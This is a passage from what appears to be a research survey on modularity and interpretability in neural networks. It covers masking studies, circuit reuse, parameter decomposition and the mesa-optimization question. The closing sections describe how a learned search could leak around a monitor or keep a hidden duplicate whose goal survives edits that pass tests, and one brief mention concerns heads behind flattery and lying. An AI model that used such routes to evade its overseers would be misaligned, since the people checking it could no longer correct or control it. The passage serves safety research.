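Comparing a trained network with a random one measures directly how much a mask can create. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, made this comparison with BERT, an early transformer language model. They learned masks for three language tasks, along with a small new output layer for each. They then repeated the procedure after resetting BERT's main layers to random values, and again after also resetting the vectors that represent its words. These are the scores, out of 100:

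| Task | Trained BERT | Main layers reset | Everything reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Analyzing sentence structure | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Recognizing names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Random layers come within six points of BERT's score of 93.4 on parts of speech, so that score is not strong evidence that BERT's main layers learned them. The 33-point gap for sentence structure is much better evidence of learning. Cao and colleagues mostly masked whole neurons, and a mask over individual weights can more easily create a solution. Csordás and colleagues didn't compare their results with those of a random model. Lepori and colleagues did, and three of their patterns of results did not differ significantly from the random model's.

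Changing the mask's training objective can also help. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) adapts Cao and colleagues' method so that a mask can be trained to reproduce the model's own output probabilities instead of the correct answers. This objective does not reward a mask for improving on the model's answers, though the masked model could still reach the same outputs through a different computation. The adapted method can also replace the removed activations with those from an altered input instead of zeros.

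Inverting a mask is a stronger test, because the remaining weights haven't been selected to do anything. If the network fails at the first sum without that sum's weights, it must have needed at least some of them. But in the double-addition networks, the missing weights included connections from the first pair's inputs and to its outputs, which any method of calculating that sum would need. Csordás and colleagues therefore also tried removing only the hidden weights, keeping every input and output connection. The networks then got about 90 percent of answers right on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights were missing.

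The researchers were surprised by this result and couldn't fully explain it. They suggest that a network contains several subnetworks that can each do the task well. If so, it learned addition more than twice, and the mask for each sum captures only one way to calculate it. But the result would also fit a network with a shared adder that neither mask captured. Their other test makes this less likely. When the input and output layers kept only the connections in the joint mask, removing the first sum's hidden weights damaged that sum far more than the second. Removing the hidden weights of both masks together would test directly for a shared adder, because an adder outside both masks would keep both sums working.

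## Whether networks reuse the parts they learn

The small networks that Csordás and colleagues studied on simple arithmetic seem to have learned addition twice, which would mean they had parts but didn't reuse them. Later studies, mostly of transformers, have found more mixed results. These studies use "reuse" to mean either sharing or composition. Two tasks share a component if both need it. A network composes components if it can feed the result of one into another in more than one arrangement, for instance by sending a sum to a multiplier in one task and to a comparison in another.

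Sharing components is a weaker property than composing them, because two tasks can share a component while using it for different purposes. Composing also requires one component to produce its result in a format that the next can use. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its theory of how language models generalize. Training first has to recover separate modules, and those modules then have to combine correctly on new problems. A model that has learned only an entangled template can't combine modules this way, because the template works only in the context where the model learned it.

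### Two subroutines in one task

Lepori and colleagues tested whether networks divide a single task into parts. Their image networks had to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one task, three pictures showed one shape inside another and touching it, while the fourth broke this rule. A network could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn to recognize the combination without separating the two conditions. Other tasks replaced one condition with the number of shapes.

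The researchers froze each trained network and, for each condition, learned a mask that selects a subnetwork of its weights, using examples in which only that condition mattered. If the network checks the conditions separately, the "inside" subnetwork should do better when the odd picture breaks only the "inside" condition than when it breaks only the "touching" one. With that subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should do better on the "touching" case. They ran the same test on BERT-Small, a small language model, using sentences whose subject and verb (or noun and pronoun) had to have a particular number, singular or plural.

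In all 16 combinations of network design, task and condition, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own condition than on the other. Removing the subnetworks is a harder test, and it produced a significant difference in only eight combinations. In ResNet-50 networks trained on number and touching, for example, removing the "touching" subnetwork left performance on number largely intact, but removing the "number" subnetwork gave little sign that the two were separate. Lepori and colleagues conclude that "touching" has a small, modular subnetwork while "number" is more spread out. But their table of mask sizes shows that the "touching" subnetwork was not small in two of the three networks, where its masks kept about 6 to 8 million weights and the "number" masks kept fewer than 700,000.

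Pretraining BERT-Small on ordinary text made the separation more consistent. Pretraining the image networks made no clear difference, but it used only the same artificial pictures, so the contrast may come from the training data rather than a difference between language and vision.

Masks on random, untrained networks also produced subnetworks that handled one condition better than the other, so this half of the test is weak evidence. Removing those subnetworks, however, reduced random ResNets to chance on both conditions, while random BERT models often stayed better at the condition whose subnetwork was missing. This control supports the ablation results, but it somewhat favors the trained networks because the researchers chose the mask settings that gave each trained network the largest ablation difference on validation data, then reused those settings on the random networks.

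These experiments are good evidence that some networks learn separate parts for separate conditions. They can't show that networks reuse these parts, because each network learned only one rule and each part therefore had only one use.

### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model completes a sentence about John and Mary, for example, with the name that hasn't been repeated. In the other, it is given a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the color of one. They traced the circuit for each task with path patching, a form of activation patching in which a change reaches only chosen later components.

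In the name task, some heads detect that a name occurs twice. Inhibition heads then steer the "mover" heads away from that name, and the mover heads copy the other name. In the color task, mostly the same heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice. Here, "content gatherer" heads direct the mover heads to the object the question is about, and the mover heads copy its color. Of the 32 heads that mattered for either task, 25 (78 percent) mattered for both.

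Unrelated tasks overlapped much less. A task about choosing a later year shared 3 of its 18 components with the name task and 4 with the color task. Naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with both. Merullo and colleagues picked the color task because its strategy looked similar to that of the name task, so the 78 percent overlap between those two isn't typical.

GPT-2 Medium always answers the color question with one of the three listed colors, but it picks the right one only 49.6 percent of the time. Its inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colors. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads to attend only to the two wrong colors, and did the same with one "negative mover" head, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7 percent, and the model made no new mistakes.

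The rise in accuracy is weak evidence, since the researchers had to know the answer to decide where the heads should attend. Forcing the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1 percent just by making the wrong colors less likely. The behavior of the mover heads is better evidence because the researchers hadn't altered them. These heads attended less to the wrong colors and contributed about three times as much to the correct answer. The inhibition and mover heads thus work together on colors as they do on names, which is limited evidence of composing.

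GPT-2 doesn't use this combination well by itself, though. Merullo and colleagues suspect that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads. The main content gatherer heads are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so the gatherer heads have little opportunity to pass information to the inhibition heads. If they are right, the obstacle is the one Csordás and colleagues proposed, getting data to the right place, rather than the lack of a suitable part.

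The overlap also shrank in larger models. When heads were ranked by their direct effect on the answer, the two tasks shared five of their top ten in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the name-task heads in GPT-2 XL still acted as mover heads on the color task, so the larger model may have more heads that can copy and may rely on different ones for different tasks. An engineer who wanted to disable copying would then have to find all of them. The analysis was preliminary, but it suggests that results from small models may overstate how much large models reuse heads across tasks.

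However, different sets of heads aren't always separate mechanisms. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied language models' tendency to reuse material from their prompts. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly shared a core that transferred from one family of relations to another.

### What an overlap figure can mean

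High overlap can mean that two tasks reuse one function or that two functions are entangled in the same units. Two tiny networks show why the amount of overlap can't distinguish these two cases. Each network receives two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, and has two hidden ReLU units and two outputs.

The first network takes the positions *a* and *b* of two points on a road, in meters, and outputs the distance between them in meters and in centimeters. Its two hidden units compute *a* − *b* and *b* − *a*, and the ReLU replaces the negative result with zero, so the two values that remain add up to the distance. One output is this sum, and the other is 100 times the sum. For *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, the hidden units hold 4 and 0, and the outputs are 4 and 400.

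The second network just reports *a* and *b* separately, but its hidden units hold mixtures of them:

$$h_1=a+b,\qquad h_2=a+2b,\qquad a=2h_1-h_2,\qquad b=h_2-h_1$$

For 7 and 3, the hidden units hold 10 and 13, and the outputs are 7 and 3.

In both networks, each task needs the two hidden units and its own output unit. The tasks therefore share two of the four units, so the IoU is 0.5. Removing either hidden unit damages both tasks. Yet only the first network has a common result to reuse, a distance that it calculates once and uses twice.

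A more precise intervention distinguishes the two networks. Adding 1 to both hidden units of the second network raises *a* by 1 and leaves *b* unchanged, because the two tasks depend on different combinations of the same activations. In the first network, any change to the hidden units that alters the distance in meters also alters it in centimeters.

The same ambiguity affects language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found 17 components in the circuits for every task it tested in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were the dense parts of transformer blocks and three were attention heads. Each dense part counts as one component, so two tasks can share it while using different features within it, which makes overlap likely. One of the three heads sent about eight times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt, which does not look like a step that all the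 tasks share. But the paper also cautions against treating overlap only as a defect of the method, since models may learn general operations, such as retrieving information from the prompt, that help with many tasks.

Tasks may also share components only because their answers have the same form. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that some components transferred between two tasks, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer. The paper acknowledges that its comparison can't distinguish a shared way of combining evidence from a shared way of producing the answer. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) identifies two things to compare when tasks share a head: which facts the head responds to and how its output affects later components. If either differs between the tasks, the head may not have the same function in both.

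Measured overlap also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads involved in flattery and lying. For each task, it selects a number of heads equal to the square root of the model's total. In a model with 400 heads, that means 20 per task, and two random selections of 20 would share about one head. The paper also compares the overlap with that of random selections that have the same number of heads in each layer, because two tasks may both rely on late layers without sharing a function.

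### Combining circuits for string operations

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tried to combine circuits directly. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten ways of editing a string. Given A B C D, for example, "reverse" produces D C B A, "swap" exchanges the first and last letters to give D B C A, "shift" gives B C D A, "echo" gives A B C D D, and "repeat" gives the whole string twice.

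For each operation, they then learned a mask that selects activations instead of weights and replaces the rest with their averages. They trained the masks to reproduce the model's own predictions, not the correct answers. In small transformers they had compiled from known programs, the method recovered every relevant neuron.

Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. For comparison, two random sets the size of the largest circuit, which kept 39 percent of the activations, would have an IoU of 0.24. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more, with about 60 percent of the smaller circuit inside the larger, which is more than random selection would give. Despite this overlap, these circuits did comparatively badly on one another's tasks.

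The copy circuit was the smallest and lay largely inside the others. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy a string, with 90 percent accuracy for repeat, but the copy circuit couldn't do their operations. This fits the idea that the larger circuits contain a copying function, but it doesn't show that they use it as a step in their own operations. Mondorf and colleagues also raise the question of whether they do.

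Mondorf and colleagues combined two circuits by keeping every activation that belonged to either. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo alone, but their combination did so with 78 percent accuracy. The combined swap and reverse circuits reached 33 percent accuracy on shift. The researchers interpret these results as evidence of some modularity.

The combined circuits' outputs aren't evidence that the network composed the two operations. Repeating and reversing A B C D gives D C B A D C B A, but the combined circuit gave A B C D D. Swapping and reversing it gives A C B D, but that combination gave B C D A. In both cases, the combined circuit performed a different operation that the full network had already learned, possibly just because a larger piece of the network retains more of its abilities. Adding the same number of randomly chosen activations to one circuit,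 instead of a second circuit, would test this explanation. Combining the reverse circuit with the swap circuit also lowered accuracy on the reverse task from 96 to 45 percent.

*CircuitTree* (2026) reports less interference. It takes circuits for individual speech sounds from a classifier based on the speech model HuBERT and joins them to recognize syllables. The joined circuits were 64.8 percent accurate, compared with 66.0 percent when run separately.

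### Recombining parts of a sparse network

Shi and colleagues tested recombination in the networks they had trained on five arithmetic rules. To find the weights that matter for rule *r*, they estimated how much removing each weight *θ* would change that rule's output $f_r$:

$$S_r=\theta^2\,\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\partial f_r}{\partial\theta}\right\|^2$$

They also measured the change directly by setting one weight to zero at a time. The mask for a rule keeps the top quarter of the weights in each matrix, except those with almost no effect.

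Their specialization score is called *M*. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule *r*, and there are *R* rules, the weight scores

$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-1/R}{1-1/R}$$

*M* averages these scores, counting more important weights more heavily. With five rules, a weight that serves only one scores 1, one that serves two equally scores 0.375, and one that serves all five equally scores 0. The calculation ignores a weight's importance for any rule whose mask excludes that weight. A weight that just misses the top quarter for a second rule can therefore look fully specialized, which makes *M* somewhat too high.

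A weak L1 penalty (also called the Lasso) made the masked subnetworks more accurate without making them much smaller. Raising its strength from 1 to 5 made them far smaller and kept their accuracy close to the full network's. In the deepest block of hidden weights, the median *M* was 0.481 at a strength of 1. At 5, it reached the 0.883 mentioned earlier, then leveled off, with 0.874 at 10. A penalty on squared weights, which shrinks weights without removing many, left larger and less specialized subnetworks.

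The fifth rule, *a*(*a* + *b*), can be built from the others. Shi and colleagues used the addition subnetwork to calculate *a* + *b*, rounded its output to zeros and ones, and fed the result and *a* into the multiplication subnetwork. In a second arrangement, they calculated *a*² and *ab* separately and added them. With penalties of 5 and 10, both arrangements matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on the fifth rule without retraining.

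The subnetworks are therefore good enough to serve as parts in a new calculation, but the researchers connected them, by converting each output to the input format and feeding it back in. The same procedure could work with the intact network, run once for the sum and again for the product. Connecting subnetworks this way also worked without a penalty, though the subnetworks were much larger. The experiment doesn't show whether the network uses its own addition weights when it calculates *a*(*a* + *b*) in a single pass.

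*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) comes closer to testing composition inside a network. It transfers internal representations of a function or a programming language between prompts and checks whether the model then behaves accordingly. In a toy model whose attention covers only a limited window of text, these transfers worked almost perfectly, even when combined. A model with unrestricted attention predicted text about as well but showed much weaker reuse of functions at the positions tested, though the paper notes that it may keep a reusable representation elsewhere. A limited window probably forces information through fewer positions, which would favor storing it in a common format. If so, reuse depends partly on how a network's architecture lets information travel, and good performance alone doesn't show whether the network reuses its parts.

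## Looking for modules in units other than neurons

Most of the methods so far use units defined by the architecture (neurons, weights or attention heads). But single neurons often serve several features, and one feature can involve many neurons, so a network could have separate parts in some other set of units even if its neurons don't appear to form separate groups.

### One layer in two sets of coordinates

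Take a layer that receives two numbers, triples the first and passes on the second unchanged. These are two independent computations, and the weights keep them apart:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees on both sides of the layer. The first signal then raises both neurons equally, while the second raises one and lowers the other. If the neighboring layers compensate for the rotation, the network computes the same function as before, but the weights become

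$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

For signals of 4 and 2, the two input neurons now hold 1.41 and 4.24. The layer turns these into 7.07 and 9.90, and undoing the rotation gives the correct values, 12 and 2.

After the rotation, every weight contributes to both computations. The n-cut of the best division rises from 0 to 0.67, and each cluster in that division contains half of each computation. Removing either neuron damages both signals, and a weight mask can't separate them. Rescaling a neuron also changes the graph without changing the function, but unlike this rotation, it never connects neurons that were unconnected.

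The rotation is harmless only where the network is linear. Suppose a ReLU is applied to the signals 3 and −1. In the original coordinates, it replaces −1 with 0. In the rotated coordinates, the neurons hold 2.83 and 1.41, so the ReLU changes neither, and rotating back still gives 3 and −1. This is why the rotation problem affects a transformer's residual stream but not the hidden layer of a ReLU network.

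Even there, features needn't match neurons, because a network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent five features as directions in a plane that point to the corners of a pentagon, provided that few features are present at once. Rotating the axes can correct a poor choice of axes, but it can't give each of the five features its own axis, so superposition needs a different remedy.

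### The Local Interaction Basis

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the simpler possibility that a layer has no more features than dimensions and researchers are using the wrong axes. They looked for axes along which features in neighboring layers interact as little as possible.

It first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to vary equally. It then works backward from the output, calculating the Jacobian, the table of effects that small changes in one layer have on the next. The new axes are the Jacobian's singular vectors, perpendicular directions ordered by the size of their effect, and the method drops any that have no effect. In the rotated layer above, if the two signals vary independently and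 equally, the singular vectors are the two diagonals, with effects of 3 and 1, so the method recovers both computations.

The researchers then built a graph of how strongly features in adjacent layers interact and divided it with the Leiden algorithm, using a version of Newman's *Q*. They used PCA alone as a baseline to test whether the second step helps.

The method helped most in small dense networks trained on CIFAR-10. The new axes needed fewer interactions than PCA's in every layer of all five networks, and in the network examined most closely, keeping 25 connections between each pair of layers preserved almost all of the accuracy. The method also found one direction in each layer that distinguished animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. Setting the value along that direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6 to 54.6 percent,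 which is good evidence that the network uses it to separate the two categories. The networks were weak classifiers, though, only somewhat better than a simple linear method.

Results were mixed for transformers that add numbers modulo 113. These networks convert numbers into waves of several frequencies, so a good division should put each frequency in its own module. Bushnaq and colleagues found this in one network, but they describe it as cherry-picked and had adjusted the Leiden algorithm's resolution for it. The other networks divided less cleanly. In GPT-2 small and a tiny model trained on children's stories, the new axes were no easier to interpret than PCA's, and the researchers found no evidence of modularity. They suspect that their starting assumption is wrong for language models, which would suggest superposition.

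Changing the axes cannot add a computation to the network, but the Leiden algorithm can return clusters even when the graph has no clear ones. PCA is a baseline only for the axes. To test the clusters, researchers could apply the whole procedure to networks that had memorized random labels, or compare each graph's *Q* with that of shuffled copies.

### Clusters of autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a method designed for superposition. It is a small additional network that converts a layer's activations *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimizes

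$$\lVert x-\text{Dec}(f)\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second counts the active features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the original activations.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered about 16,000 such features from a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2b. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which features were active in each block of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). For two features, let $m_{11}$ be the number of blocks in which both were active, $m_{00}$ the number in which neither was, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ the numbers in which only one was. Their similarity is the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no events:

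$$\phi=\frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{(m_{11}+m_{10})(m_{01}+m_{00})(m_{11}+m_{01})(m_{10}+m_{00})}}$$

Spectral clustering then divided the features into as many groups, or "lobes", as the researchers requested. With two lobes, one was most active in code and mathematics and the other in English prose. With three, the prose lobe split mainly into one for dialogue and short messages and one for scientific papers. The lobe for code and mathematics also appeared with four other measures of co-occurrence, so it doesn't depend on the choice of phi.

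Features in the same lobe also tended to point in similar directions, although the clustering hadn't used directions. Li and colleagues compared this result with two baselines. The real features exceeded the baseline with shuffled cluster labels by 954 standard deviations and the one with random directions by 74. As with the shuffled image classifiers, these figures show that there is an effect but don't show that it is large.

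Those baselines also don't show that the lobes are parts of the model's computation. Programs contain both brackets and variable names, so features for the two will occur together in any collection that mixes programs with novels. The lobes could therefore reflect how the documents differ rather than how the model works. Clustering the words themselves by the same procedure would show how much of the division comes from the text. Ablating a lobe would test its function, but the researchers didn't do this, so the lobes have only been shown to be clusters. The evidence is better for the neurons that Han and colleagues selected by task, because ablating those neurons did selective damage.

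### Splitting the weights into components

Another approach leaves the axes alone and splits the weights. The rotated layer is the sum of two simpler ones:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The first component triples the first signal and outputs nothing for the second, while the second component passes on only the second signal. Unlike a mask, this split can divide a single weight of 2 into 1.5 for one computation and 0.5 for the other. Both components have rank one, so each reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

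Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a way to learn such splits called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It represents a network's weights $\theta^*$ as a sum of components $P_c$, each of which can extend over every layer, and trains the components with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\text{MSE}\Big(\theta^*,\sum_c P_c\Big)$$

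$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}=D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

The first loss makes the components add up to the original weights. For the second, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output for input *x*, then adds up only the few most influential ones to get $\kappa(x)$. The loss penalizes the difference *D* between this reduced network's output and the original's. The third loss penalizes the singular values λ of the components in use (those with $s_c$ equal to 1) in each layer *l*, raised to a power *p* below 1. This favors components that read from and write to few directions.

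Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy networks for which they could work out the correct components. In one, two hidden dimensions represented five features, and in another, ten represented 40. The learned components pointed almost exactly in the right directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996 (1 is perfect), but were about 11 and 7 percent too small. The smaller network needed an adjustment because training on it was unstable. A third network had 50 neurons and approximated 100 functions, one for each input. The method found a component for each function, though some components also carried part of a second function. This mixing was more common when the neurons were split between two layers.

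Known answers are the best baseline, but they exist only for toy models. The method also needs a lot of compute, because each component is as large as the network. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, uses rank-one pieces of single weight matrices, called subcomponents. A separate network estimates the importance *g* of each subcomponent for each input, from 0 to 1. During training, the newer method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1, and the output must stay the same. It should therefore be possible to remove unimportant subcomponents, partly or completely, in any combination.

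Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* why this requirement matters. Suppose we made a separate component for every training example, designed only to reproduce the network's output on that example perfectly. We would need just one component at a time, but the components would form a lookup table that had nothing to do with how the network computes. Turning on other examples' components at random would reveal this by ruining the output. The researchers doubt that earlier learned masks would pass such a test.

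Their own version, adversarial parameter decomposition, also searches for the combinations of removals that do the most damage. Its full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{stochastic}}+\beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{difference}}$$

The first two terms measure how much the output changes under the worst removals found and under random ones. The third keeps the importance values low, the fourth discourages subcomponents that matter for many inputs, and the last keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The first (adversarial) and fourth (frequency) terms are the main additions to the stochastic method, which researchers had previously applied to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 small.

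Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert words to activations and back. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and on average only 205 mattered at each position in a text. Many had recognizable roles, such as responding to "it" or to opening brackets. In the attention layers, subcomponents usually spanned several heads, which suggests that heads, like neurons, aren't the natural units.

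The reconstruction is imperfect. With only the important subcomponents switched on, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the level it had reached after 12 percent of its training. The supposedly unimportant subcomponents aren't always safe to remove. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, and 40.2 after 320 steps. The researchers argue that total robustness would be too strict a standard, because an adversary can combine many tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

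Two checks help show whether the method finds parts already in the network or imposes them. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one above). By contrast, transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation, used nearly all the features they were given. The second check, which compared runs with different random seeds, was less reassuring. The best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, which is far above the 0.01 for subcomponents before training but still shows that the runs didn't find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

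*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) narrows the choice by tying each weight component to the activation features it reads or writes. The paper demonstrates the method on Qwen-3-8B, which has more than a hundred times as many parameters and appears to be the largest model studied with parameter decomposition so far.

All these decompositions presuppose some modularity. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and the training losses reward solutions that fit this assumption. So the finding that only 2 percent of the subcomponents matter at a time is not, by itself, evidence of modules. A network of the same design that had memorized random text would be a better control than an untrained one, whose predictions are probably close to uniform whichever weights one removes. If the memorizing network needed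 just as few subcomponents, the small number would be weak evidence that the original network had divided its task into parts.

The subcomponents are also much smaller than a module for planning or arithmetic would be. The researchers devised a way to group subcomponents that tend to matter together, but they tuned it little and rarely used it, so it is still unclear whether the subcomponents form larger units with their own functions.

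The researchers did test whether they could change the model's behavior by editing a single subcomponent. By changing its output, they made the model complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. A conventional fine-tuning method, trained on 947 examples, made the same change with fewer side effects, both in the surrounding text and elsewhere. With only ten examples, it had fewer side effects in the surrounding text but more elsewhere. The researchers had chosen emoticons because few subcomponents seemed to handle them, so most other abilities would probably be harder to edit this way.

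## Why a separate search module would matter, and what it would have to be like

Some safety researchers hope to replace the goal that a trained network pursues, a much larger edit than changing how a language model completes an emoticon. For that to work, the network would have to search for ways to achieve its goal, and both the search and the goal would have to be separate enough from the rest of the network for someone to find them.

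### Why a network might learn to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of how a network could come to search. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training searches through possible settings of a network's weights, and it usually produces a network that does no searching of its own. If training does produce a network that searches, that network is called a mesa-optimizer.

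Training evaluates only a network's behavior, so the network's objective may differ from the one its developers intended. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would score equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the red-seeking agent would navigate just as skillfully to the wrong place. Someone able to read the two agents' objectives could have told them apart during training, which was impossible from their behavior alone.

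Hubinger and colleagues give two main reasons why training might produce a search. One is variety. Suppose that training can do *P* bits of selection in total, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and that the network will face *N* situations that each need a different policy. Building a search that contributes *x* bits in any situation costs *f*(*x*), and training spreads the rest over the *N* situations as ready-made responses. Each situation then gets

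$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose *P* is 1,000 and building each bit of search uses 50 of it. With 10 situations, using all of *P* for ready-made responses provides 100 bits per situation, while using it all for search provides only 20. With 1,000 situations, ready-made responses provide one bit per situation, and search still provides 20. Search provides more once there are more than 50 situations. This assumes that building a search uses the same amount of *P* however many situations it has to handle, and the researchers call this a toy model with questionable simplifications.

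Their other reason is compression. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more space than describing a general way to solve mazes. Training that favors short descriptions might therefore find the general method, even if it uses only one maze.

Other conditions make a network less likely to learn search. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network that learns the game doesn't need to search. A penalty on running time favors ready-made responses, and a system with a built-in search has less need to learn one. In 2019, the researchers expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems than existed then.

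They also warn against thinking of a mesa-optimizer as a subsystem, because the term describes a whole network that runs a search, however the search is laid out inside it. Even if their argument is right, it gives a reason to expect search but not a separate search module.

### Rewriting the goal

John Wentworth's alignment proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", depends on the network having a separate search module. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) assumes that a network has learned some concept of a suitable target, such as what its user intends, and has also developed a general search that can pursue many different targets. Researchers would then find both and make that concept the search's target.

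The edit would eliminate the mismatch in the maze example, because people would set the network's objective directly. They would still have to choose the right target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects researchers would have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting when the search is only partly formed, so that the system doesn't become misaligned before they edit it.

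In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth explains that by "search" he means a process that can take any of a wide range of goals and return a plan for the one it is given. Many readers had thought he meant listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, but a search may never compare two complete plans. For instance, someone who needs groceries and has a full calendar first looks for a free hour, which rules out most plans at once, and then picks a nearby store. His proposal depends on the goal being an input, so the same process would work with a different one.

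### Exposing a search and confining it

Inspecting a search and isolating it have different requirements. Researchers can inspect a search if it is recognizable somewhere in the network. They can isolate it only if every route from the search to the network's actions crosses a boundary they know about, and the network has no second copy of the search elsewhere.

Imagine a network that controls a robot in an office and works like this:

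```
situation → plan generator → evaluator → best plan → action
                                 ↑
                                goal
```

The generator proposes trips to the kitchen, the mailroom and the charging station. With the kitchen as the goal, the evaluator scores them 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, and the robot goes to the kitchen. In this network, researchers can read the plans, the scores and the goal, and block any plan between the evaluator and the action. They can also replace the goal with the mailroom, which changes the scores to 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 and sends the robot there.

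A **leak** is an influence on the robot's action that bypasses some or all of the search. Suppose the network also has a habit of going to the kitchen, which adds 0.8 to that option just before the robot acts. As long as the kitchen is the goal, the habit and the search favor the same option, so nobody notices the habit. When the goal changes to the mailroom, the search scores the kitchen 0.2 and the mailroom 0.9, but the habit raises the kitchen to 1.0, so the robot still goes to the kitchen. Researchers can read the search as easily as before, but the reading no longer predicts what the robot does, and blocking the search's output doesn't stop the habit. A leak can also start inside the search. If some of the generator's plans reach the action without passing through the evaluator, a monitor on the evaluator's output will miss them.

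Now suppose that instead of a habit, the network has a duplicate generator and evaluator, with a separate goal input, which it uses only when a corridor is blocked. Researchers who have found only the main copy can read it correctly and will usually predict the robot's behavior, but they won't know the duplicate's goal. Confinement fails completely, because editing or disconnecting the main copy leaves the duplicate working. In tests with open corridors, the edit would look successful.

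**A merged goal.** Finally, suppose there is one search and no leak, but the evaluator has no goal input. Its weights give high scores to plans that end in the kitchen. Engineers can still confine the search by blocking its output, but they can't retarget it without retraining the evaluator. Researchers can read the plans and scores but have to infer the goal from them. If the coffee machine has always been in the kitchen, they can't tell whether the evaluator favors reaching the kitchen or reaching the machine until they give it a plan that reaches only one.

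Being able to see a network's search would be useful even without a way to confine or retarget it. A commenter on Wentworth's proposal suggests that developers who could read a network's target could restart training with different settings until the target was the one they wanted.

### Reasons to expect a separate search

Wentworth argues that training favors compact solutions, because a solution that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, which makes it easier to find. A general search is compact when a network faces many kinds of problem, because the network can use one process for all of them. It can also reuse that process within a single problem. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, a route finder can first look for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. If the destination were built into the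 procedure, the network would need a new copy for every stage. This reuse within a problem is the best argument for a separate goal input, because it applies even to a network whose overall goal never changes.

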